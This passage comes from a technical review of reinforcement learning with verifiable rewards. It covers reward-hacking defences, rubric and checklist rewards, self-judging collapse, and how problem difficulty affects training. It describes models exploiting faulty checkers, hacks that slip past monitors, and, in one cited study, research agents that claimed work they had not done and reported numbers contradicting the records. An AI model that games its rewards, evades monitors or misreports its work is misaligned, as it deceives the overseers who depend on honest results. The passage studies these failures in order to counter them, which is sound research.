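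A developer can get that information by running a stricter, held-out check on a sample of current responses and keeping its verdicts out of the reward. The gap between the two checks' pass rates can mislead, because it equals the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. If each share is 10 per cent, the gap is zero even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. In Zhang's work, a large but steady excess of reward did little harm, so a rising false-positive rate is more worrying than a high one. The stricter check also has to continue throughout the run. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the model tried to cheat, failed and gave up, then later cheated successfully.

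A stricter checker can also supply part of the reward. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and an exact one. Using the exact checker every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The model usually kept the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but it also reasoned correctly. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

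Moya and colleagues used correctness labels more selectively. Their method lowers the probability of the hacks that an audit finds, after removing the part of the correction that would slow the growth in acceptance. With labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, the digit-replacing model reached 95.2 per cent correct, compared with 2.2 per cent under ordinary GRPO. That is a very large improvement from a partial audit, but the labels were accurate and there was one obvious hack to find.

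Hardening the checker against known exploits gives less lasting protection. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers retrained a language-model judge on the exploits they had found. This cut false positives during training from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found exploits that the retrained judge accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

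Abstaining means leaving responses out of training when their reward looks doubtful, usually because a monitor has flagged them. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time and the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks. If each caught hack gets a reward of 0 and the misses are random, hacking has an average reward of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for honest attempts, and should disappear. If the training program drops caught hacks instead, they are not penalised, and every remaining hack gets a reward of 1. If the monitor always misses one style of hack, that style gets a reward of 1 under either rule, so training reinforces it. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, reports that both dropping and penalising flagged responses failed to prevent hacking when the monitor made systematic errors.

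*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same project's alternative. The model trains on responses that a monitor flags, but those updates can change only a separate set of added parameters, which the developer deletes after training. The monitor's verdict never affects the reward, so the model has no incentive to hide from it. Deleting the parameters can remove even hacks that the monitor missed. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

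Human examples can also discourage hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations. On *Countdown-Code*, this nearly matched the accuracy of training on the true reward and produced very little hacking, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations were themselves hacks. A KL penalty, by contrast, only keeps the model close to its starting mix of correct answers and errors. In Li and colleagues' network, when each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty prevented the decline in hacking that otherwise occurred and lowered accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent.

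Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. For now, the easiest protection may be to clean the data before training starts. *Countdown-Code*'s cheating examples stayed in the training data because they had passed the tests, and keeping only examples that solved the original problem removed the inherited hacking.

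## Can tasks without a mechanical check supply a usable reward?

An audit for reward hacking works only if someone can tell which responses were correct, and for many tasks no program can do this. Some of these tasks have one right answer that can be worded in many ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) use the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". In 16 attempts, a model produced ten different wordings with much the same meaning, but a string comparison would reward only the single word "No".

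An instruction with several parts may have no reference answer. For example, many different responses would satisfy a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". An all-or-nothing reward would give zero to both four good bullet points about Paris and an essay about Rome, even though the bullet points are closer to the request. Essays and research analysis are even harder to score, because readers can disagree about what the work had to achieve.

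Any substitute for the mechanical check relies on a prediction of what a competent reader would decide, which RLVR had removed. Developers can try to make that prediction more accurate by giving the judge a reference answer or a list of criteria.

### Judge models, reference answers and rubrics

The simplest substitute is a judge model that rates each response from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer to compare it against. A rubric goes further and lists criteria for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward from $k$ criteria as

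$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Ordinary RLVR is the special case with one criterion, such as a matching answer.

The weights are hard to choose. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a medical question has one of each. An answer that misses the essential point but meets the other three criteria scores $1.9/2.9\approx0.66$. An answer that makes the essential point and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two criteria gets the same score, though few doctors would call the two answers equally good. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating, without using the formula.

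In one experiment, the team trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
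| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge the reference answer, without a rubric, added 7.8 points over plain ratings. A rubric written without the reference answer performed about the same as a rating that used it, with a difference of only 0.3 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from expert knowledge, which a rubric then makes easier to apply. Rubrics helped small judges the most, while a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision, worked poorly. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may reflect that model's biases. But accuracy also rose, by up to 7 per cent relative to training on plain ratings, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that hardly depends on a judge.

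Rubrics can also work alongside mechanical checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project in which combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. In another, rubrics penalised faulty mathematical reasoning that an answer-matcher would have rewarded.

### What a checklist gains and loses

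A checklist is a rubric of equally weighted yes-or-no requirements, and the reward is the fraction that the judge finds met. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) works out when this reward gives a better training signal than one verdict on the whole response.

Averaging reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of $K$ verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. But the average also pays for incomplete work. If the judge accepts a met requirement with probability $t$ and an unmet one with probability $f$, then a response that meets a share $s$ of the requirements earns

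$$f+(t-f)\,s$$

on average, although the ideal reward is zero whenever $s<1$. For complete responses, the checklist gives an update at least as close to the ideal as long as $t$ is no lower than the rate at which the single verdict accepts complete responses. For incomplete ones, it is enough that

$$\big(f+(t-f)s\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le F,$$

where $F$ is the rate at which the single verdict accepts incomplete responses.

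Dash and colleagues measured these rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87.3 per cent of the requirements that were met and 28.3 per cent of those that were not. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 47.7 per cent of the complete ones and 33.8 per cent of the incomplete ones. For the request about Paris, which has three requirements, these rates give the following rewards and average squared errors if the errors are independent.

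| Requirements met | Ideal reward | Checklist reward | Checklist error | Single-verdict reward | Single-verdict error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The checklist is far more accurate than the single verdict on complete responses but less accurate on those that miss one requirement. It may still work well for training on the latter, because GRPO compares responses with one another. A complete response scores 0.20 higher than a nearly complete one on the checklist, and 0.14 higher on the single verdict. With eight requirements, the checklist's gap falls to 0.07, though its noise falls too. When the list is long, meeting the last requirement therefore adds very little reward. Developers can offset this by scaling down the reward for incomplete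 responses, which one version of Dash and colleagues' method includes as an option.

To test checklists in training, the team trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on 56,339 prompts whose constraints a program could check. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and GPT-OSS models judged the responses without access to the program's results. After 500 steps of GRPO, the score on IFEval's 541 prompts rose from 73.9 to 84.2 per cent with the 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0 per cent with the 120-billion-parameter judge. With the program's results as the reward, the score reached 88.9 per cent.

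In shorter runs of 200 steps with the smaller judge, R1's checklists led to a score of 82.4 per cent and the true list of constraints to 85.9. Using the program instead of the judge led to 87.2. Imperfect checklists therefore account for more of the remaining loss than imperfect verdicts. When Command R7B wrote the checklists itself, the score was only 75.1.

The checklist format matters less than the headline gain suggests. With the smaller judge, it beat a single verdict by 3.4 points, but with the larger judge the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6 per cent. A stronger judge's verdicts are less noisy, so averaging over checklist items helps less. The single verdict may also be better than its measured error rates imply, because a judge can rightly reject a response for a fault the program doesn't test, such as listing a book in the wrong genre. Every prompt in the experiment had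 a mechanical check, so the results are weak evidence about requirements that nobody can state as separate items.

### When the policy supplies its own reward

Using the policy as its own judge avoids running a second model, but because the two share parameters, an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, whereas with a separate, fixed judge the reward can rise only if the responses change. Dash and colleagues call the resulting failure "always-yes collapse". In their run, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 steps while the measured reward improved. In a separate run with the starting model as the judge, the score was almost unchanged after 200 steps, which suggests that the drop came from the shared updates and not just from a weak judge.

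To stabilise self-judging, the team also trained the model on labelled verdicts and on its own clearer verdicts about recent responses, and penalised it for approving items in failed responses. The best version reached 77.0 per cent after 100 steps, a modest gain that still required labels from outside the model.

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), the method of Xiao and colleagues, anchors the model's judgment to a reference answer. The policy first writes a solution $s$ and then a final answer $a$. CER asks how likely the reference answer $a^*$ would be after the kinds of solution that lead to $a$:

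$$\rho(a,a^*)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,a)}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s',q)\big]\approx\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,q)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the question and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are solutions sampled from the policy, which can be the rollouts it has already generated for the update. Suppose there are two. After the first, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "It is not deterministic" 0.3 and "Yes" 0.05. After the second, it gives them 0.1, 0.05 and 0.8. If the reference is "No", the paraphrase earns

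$$\frac{0.3\times0.6+0.05\times0.1}{0.3+0.05}\approx0.53.$$

The bare "No" also receives a reward of 0.53, and "Yes" receives 0.13. Averaged over the policy's own responses, CER equals the probability of producing the reference answer exactly, so it gives the same total credit as an exact-match reward but spreads it over related answers.

A wrong answer can earn partial reward if it is related to the right one. One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The right answer, 14, earned 0.752, but 13 earned 0.313, and 94 almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward for 13 to its numerical closeness, but the formula does not include the distance between numbers. The answer 13 scores well because the model assigns a high probability to 14 after the solutions that lead to 13. A model that often confuses two answers will therefore reward the wrong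 one when the other is correct. The reference answer limits this problem, because a wrong answer earns little if the model assigns the reference a low probability after the solutions that lead to the wrong answer.

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 50,000 university questions in subjects other than mathematics and, separately, on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

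| Reward | 4B, general | 8B, general | 4B, mathematics | 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Probability of the reference answer (VeriFree) | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Judge model with the reference answer | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Rules | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| CER | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Average of rules and CER | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

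CER clearly beats exact match, but on general questions it leads rules and the judge model by only about a point or less, and there is only one result per setting. It was also slower than rules, taking 67 hours rather than 55 for the smaller model on general questions. Both general benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they don't show whether the models write better free-form answers. Because CER needs a reference answer, it can help with the quantum physics question but not with an essay.

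### Partial credit for a small search agent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit on questions that do have reference answers. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several linked facts. One reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Another was token F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Leiden University", then "University of Leiden" gets 0 for exact match and 0.8 for F1, while the wrong answer "Utrecht University" gets 0.5 for F1. The last reward was F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any response in the right format.

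Each reward had three runs with different random seeds, all on the MuSiQue question set. The table shows the average exact-match score on seven benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint within the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2 per cent.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
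| F1 with format minimum | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward performed worst every time, even when the models were scored on exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that it gave too many groups identical rewards. Early in training, fewer than 5 per cent of rollouts matched exactly. With five rollouts per question, a rate of 4.7 per cent means that at least 79 per cent of groups contain no exact match ($0.953^5\approx0.79$) and so provide no training signal. The team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so this explanation remains untested.

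Partial credit may mainly have taught the models to finish with an answer. On the multi-step benchmarks, 22.8 per cent of attempts by the models trained on exact match ended without an answer, compared with 12.7 per cent for F1 and 5.0 per cent for the format minimum. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models were right slightly more often than the others.

Jayadas and colleagues tested one model on one training corpus with three seeds. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last in all three seeds with a probability of $(1/3)^3=1/27$, or about 0.037. But they had not registered that prediction in advance, so the relevant probability is that any one of the rewards would come last every time, which is $3/27$, or about 0.11. They also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported. In the longest comparison, which ran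 to step 310, exact match recovered to 31.8 per cent and overtook F1 with the format minimum. Exact match may start slowly, or need more than five rollouts per question. The team also cites an experiment on models of at least 3 billion parameters in which F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. Their results make exact match a doubtful default for this small model in short runs, but they don't establish a rule for small models.

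### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

Developers might not need a reward for open-ended work if training on checkable tasks also improved it. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026) by varying the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run. The reward model never saw a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the response to another model's.

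| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions in many subjects, judge with reference answer | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions in many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
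| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved conversation, but only to a limit that more checkable data did not raise. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team had trained on 46 times as many prompts with a judge and reference answers, scored 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The two scored within a point of each other on MATH-500, though chat training trailed on the harder AIME problems, at 11.7 against 14.3 per cent.

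The chat result doesn't mean that correctness rewards are unnecessary. Earlier Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, so similar gains here may partly reflect abilities that almost any reinforcement learning brings out. The conversation benchmarks also favour the reward model, because both measure preference. Still, the chat-trained model kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, so longer, tidier responses can't explain the whole lead.

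### Whether better judges will be enough

Dash and colleagues present learned checklists as a way to extend RLVR beyond tasks with exact checks, and their results support this for instructions that divide into clear requirements. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they do not claim that open-ended work is permanently out of reach.

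Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the tasks.

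The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, and there were only two cases. The experiment also measured performance at only one point in time, so it can't show that the gap is growing, and it doesn't show that the lack of a reward caused the gap. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A judge that can recognise such faults might supply a useful training reward, even though its comments did not fix a paper already under way.

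Checklists are hard to turn into a usable reward for research, though. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions that a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had not done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. An all-or-nothing reward would have given every paper a zero, leaving the agents nothing to learn from. Partial credit would have separated the papers, but it could also have rewarded invented results unless the integrity check came first.

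Expert review is also hard to scale. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who could spend days on a review, whereas R1-Zero's training required verdicts on about 5.3 million rollouts. Training on research tasks at anything like that scale needs an automatic judge that agrees with experts and keeps agreeing with them as the policy learns what the judge accepts. Neither study trained an agent on its reviewers' verdicts, so neither shows whether today's judges are good enough.

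## Which problems can a model learn from?

A model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves, even if the checker is perfect. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, which gives $1-1=0$ for every rollout when all of them succeed and $0-0=0$ when all of them fail. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because that is zero too, and training programs add a tiny constant to it only to avoid an error. These rollouts use as much computing power as any others but contribute nothing to the update.

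### How often a group contains both outcomes

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$. Squaring a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so $\mathbb{E}[r^2]=\mathbb{E}[r]=p$, and the variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p).$$

The variance, $p(1-p)$, peaks at 0.25 when the policy solves the problem half the time, and falls to zero when it always fails or always succeeds. The same expression is the rate at which the success rate changes with its log-odds. If $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, so a small increase in the log-odds raises the success rate about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent.

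All $G$ rollouts in a group succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the cost of a usable group rises steeply as problems get harder.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.997% | 16 |
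| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 99 per cent of the time wastes as many rollouts as one it solves 1 per cent of the time. The time each rollout takes depends on the task. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows Microsoft AI's timings for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 93 minutes for software engineering. If every rollout took the median time, 1,008 of them would need 118 hours of generation in mathematics and 1,562 hours in software engineering. They can run in parallel, so most of the cost is for hardware.

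*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how much a problem's success rate rose from one visit in training to the next. Problems solved one to six times in eight gained 16 to 18 percentage points, and those at the two ends of the scale gained 5 and 2. This curve is flatter than the $p(1-p)$ shape the paper describes, where $p$ is the success rate. At four successes in eight, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, more than twice its value of 0.11 at one in eight. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the shape to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is closer to the measured curve, with values of 0.50 and 0.33 at the same two success rates.

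An average score can hide how unevenly a model improves. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, split the 30 questions of AIME 2025 into easy, medium and hard by how well Olmo 3 7B did on them before training. The model solved the easy questions 22.7 per cent of the time and the medium ones 3.8 per cent, and failed the hard ones in all 32 attempts. Training greatly improved its results on the easy questions, but afterwards it still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. The model may have been able to solve some of the hard questions before training, since a model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 52 per cent chance of failing all 32.

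*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) reports a similar stall in a task of finding small targets in large, cluttered images. Another model had failed each of the 2,042 training problems in 16 attempts. Accuracy on hard test problems rose from 42.5 per cent to 53.8 after 10 steps, but had fallen to 50.0 after 200. In the first 50 steps, 44.1 per cent of the groups contained no correct answer. The paper attributes the plateau to these groups, although more than half of all groups contained a correct answer.

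### Filtering and dynamic sampling

The simplest response is to estimate each problem's success rate before training and remove problems with very high or very low rates. The estimates are unreliable when they come from few attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the model will fail every attempt on about 44 per cent of the problems it has a 5 per cent chance of solving, so a filter that removes every problem with no successes would discard them. The estimates also go out of date as the policy changes.

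Dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), filters problems during training. The trainer generates a group of answers for each problem in a batch, discards the groups whose rewards are all equal, and draws new problems until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. Without this step, each update has fewer useful groups as the model masters more problems, which makes the updates noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42 to 50 per cent on AIME 2024, the largest gain from any single change in the recipe. The team added it last, so its effect without the other changes could be different. NVIDIA also used dynamic sampling in ProRL v2, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps.

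Dynamic sampling discards rollouts after generating them, so it helps little when almost every group fails. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model solved 0.21 per cent of jigsaw problems and 0.03 per cent of clock-reading problems. Training used 32 problems per step, with eight rollouts each, and dropped groups whose rollouts all got the same reward. If every problem had the average success rate, that would leave about one mixed group every two steps for jigsaws and one every 13 steps for clocks. The clock-reading score never rose above zero, and the jigsaw score stayed at chance.

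Developers can avoid generating some of the easy groups by dropping problems the model has mastered. The ScaleRL project permanently removes a problem once its pass rate reaches 90 per cent, but the model may later forget how to solve it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that learning some training problems can lower the chance of solving others. In *ROSS* (2026), eight rollouts on one hard problem at each of five points in a run produced 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 correct answers. The final zeros could reflect forgetting or chance, since a model with a constant success rate of 15 per cent, the overall average, would fail all of the last 16 rollouts 7 per cent of the time. Occasionally retesting dropped problems would reveal real forgetting.

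A trainer can also use problems' past results to predict which ones are worth sampling. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) does this with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, so it still occasionally tries uncertain options.

### Larger groups and heavier weights

Suppose a developer can afford 64 rollouts on a problem that the policy solves 1 per cent of the time. Four groups of 16 and one group of 64 have the same chance of containing a success, $1-0.99^{64}\approx47$ per cent. The difference lies in how much a success counts. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of

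$$A=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

If 64 rollouts on a problem are split into four groups of 16 and only one succeeds, that success has a normalized advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, and the 48 rollouts in the other groups have zero advantage. In a single group of 64, the success has an advantage of $\sqrt{63}\approx7.9$, so an update averaged over all 64 rollouts reinforces it about twice as strongly. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that larger groups consistently improved average accuracy, while their effect on pass@k depended on problem difficulty. When the model already solves a problem half the time, a group of 16 almost always contains both successes and failures, so extra rollouts are better used on other problems.

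Another option is to change the objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from $\log p$ instead, whose gradient is $\nabla p/p$. The expansion

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\cdots$$

shows how the two are related. The first term is the expected reward minus 1, so ordinary training is a first-order approximation. The later terms contain $(1-p)^k$, the chance of failing $k$ times in a row, and so reward improvements in pass@k. On a problem with a 1 per cent success rate, the logarithm multiplies the gradient by 100, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies it by about 10. No multiplier helps if every sampled rollout failed.

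A model can learn from some hard problems only after many attempts. Noukhovitch proposes Never Give Up, a method for the hard problems that ordinary training leaves unsolved, and applies it to mathematics and code. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models made almost no progress on some hard programming problems for hundreds or thousands of steps and then improved abruptly. A run that mixes many kinds of problems returns to each one too rarely to reach that improvement.

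A model can learn from problems it rarely solves. *What Outcome RL Buys* tracked 60 hard problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 32 attempts. Training raised the model's success rate on them from 10 to 28 per cent, or to 31 per cent when training also reused stored rollouts.

### Starting with easier problems

A curriculum presents easier problems before harder ones, or alongside them, so the model gets some reward while it builds the skills it needs. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Rewards for partial progress, incentives for variety and finer assignment of credit all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the original problems, without any change to the algorithm.

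Results were less encouraging in competition mathematics, where *POPE* (2026) studied problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct could hardly ever solve. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration*, mixing in easy problems made pass@k on the hard ones rise faster at first but level off lower than it did with hard problems alone. Mixing in slightly easier problems did even worse.

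The difference probably comes from what the easy and hard problems share. A small graph and a large one require the same search procedure, but two competition problems may have little in common beyond the answer format. *What Outcome RL Buys* supports this explanation. Every problem rewards finishing a response within the length limit, and this skill accounted for 48 per cent of the reward variance within groups early in training. Learning to finish carried over between problems, but the paper detected no transfer of problem-specific knowledge. *RL Grokking Recipe* also warns that many hard problems have no natural series of easier ones to learn from first, and that loosely related problems may not help.

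### Giving the model a hint

A hint can make a hard problem easier without replacing it. *QuestA* (2025) adds part of a worked solution to the prompt. It proves that if the policy's chance of a correct solution is below $\delta$, there is still a substantial chance that training has not updated the model at all after about $1/\delta$ rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 rollouts all fail 37 per cent of the time. If a hint raises the rate to 5 per cent, the chance that every rollout fails falls to about the same level after 20 rollouts.

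The hints can come from the model itself or a copy of it instead of a stronger model. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), the policy sees the correct answer, explains it, and condenses the explanation into a short hint about the knowledge required. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the model to break questions into sub-questions. When a group's average reward falls below a threshold, the policy tries again with the sub-questions, and the trainer fine-tunes it to produce the successful solutions without them. Specific hints mostly improved pass@1, while more abstract ones improved pass@k.

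*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* instead shows the model the reference answer and has it revise its failed attempt. These revisions corrected 92 per cent of the failed jigsaw attempts and 57 per cent of the failed clock readings, providing correct training examples for two tasks the model had almost never solved through ordinary sampling.

Hinted solutions may not carry over to a prompt without the hint, though. *What Outcome RL Buys* found that solutions written after a hint about how to set up the problem were 400 to 580 nats less probable without it, where each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. There is little reason to expect the policy to start producing such improbable solutions unaided.

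### How many problems, and how many repeats?

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on about 1,200 problems, including this one, produced the same score. The answer key listed 12.8 for the sail problem, although the calculation comes to $\sqrt[3]{2048}\approx12.7$.

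The policy soon solved the problem on almost every attempt, yet its test scores kept rising long afterwards. When every attempt in a group succeeds, every advantage is zero, so the later gains must have come from occasional failures or from other parts of the training objective, such as an entropy bonus.

The result is better evidence about Qwen than about how much data RLVR needs. Only 8.6 of the 37.6 points went beyond the gain from correcting the answer format, and Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 also rise with random rewards. With eight training problems, Rahman and colleagues' Llama model improved far less than Qwen. Wang and colleagues also chose their example using results from an earlier run on the larger set, so a developer would need that set to choose an example the same way.

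Yang and colleagues' runs with inactive labels give a rough measure of the benefit of adding problems. Training with 80 usable problems produced 58 per cent of the gain from training with 720.

Repeating problems many times does little harm, since the policy writes new rollouts on each visit. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the amount of training fixed and varied how often each problem recurred. Results barely changed up to about 25 repetitions but got worse at 100. Large runs may stay well below 25. In the December lecture, Lambert puts the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, at more than 100 million rollouts. If those covered a million tasks, each task would get about 100 rollouts, or about six visits at 16 rollouts per visit.

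### Removing duplicates and test problems

A problem that appears five times in a dataset gets five times the training. If copies appear in both the training and test data, the test score partly measures memorization. WideSeek, a set of web-research questions, has three splits of 20,000 questions each, but only 44,632 of the 60,000 are distinct. A developer who trained a model on one split and tested it on another would be testing it on some questions it had trained on.

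Developers usually search training data for runs of several words shared with test questions and remove any problem that overlaps too much. Rewording a problem or changing its numbers defeats this check, and Lambert suspects that changed numbers hid test problems in Qwen's training data. Comparing meanings with a language model catches more of these copies but also flags problems that merely cover the same topic. The surest protection is a test written after the training data was collected, like the recent questions that Wu and colleagues gave Qwen.

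### Generating new problems

Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, have a model rewrite its own training problems as it learns. They keep an archive with a section for each kind of setting, such as science or recreation. The program picks a promising problem, rewrites it to fit a section with weak entries, and has the policy attempt the new version $K$ times. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempts succeed, its score is

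$$\hat l=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

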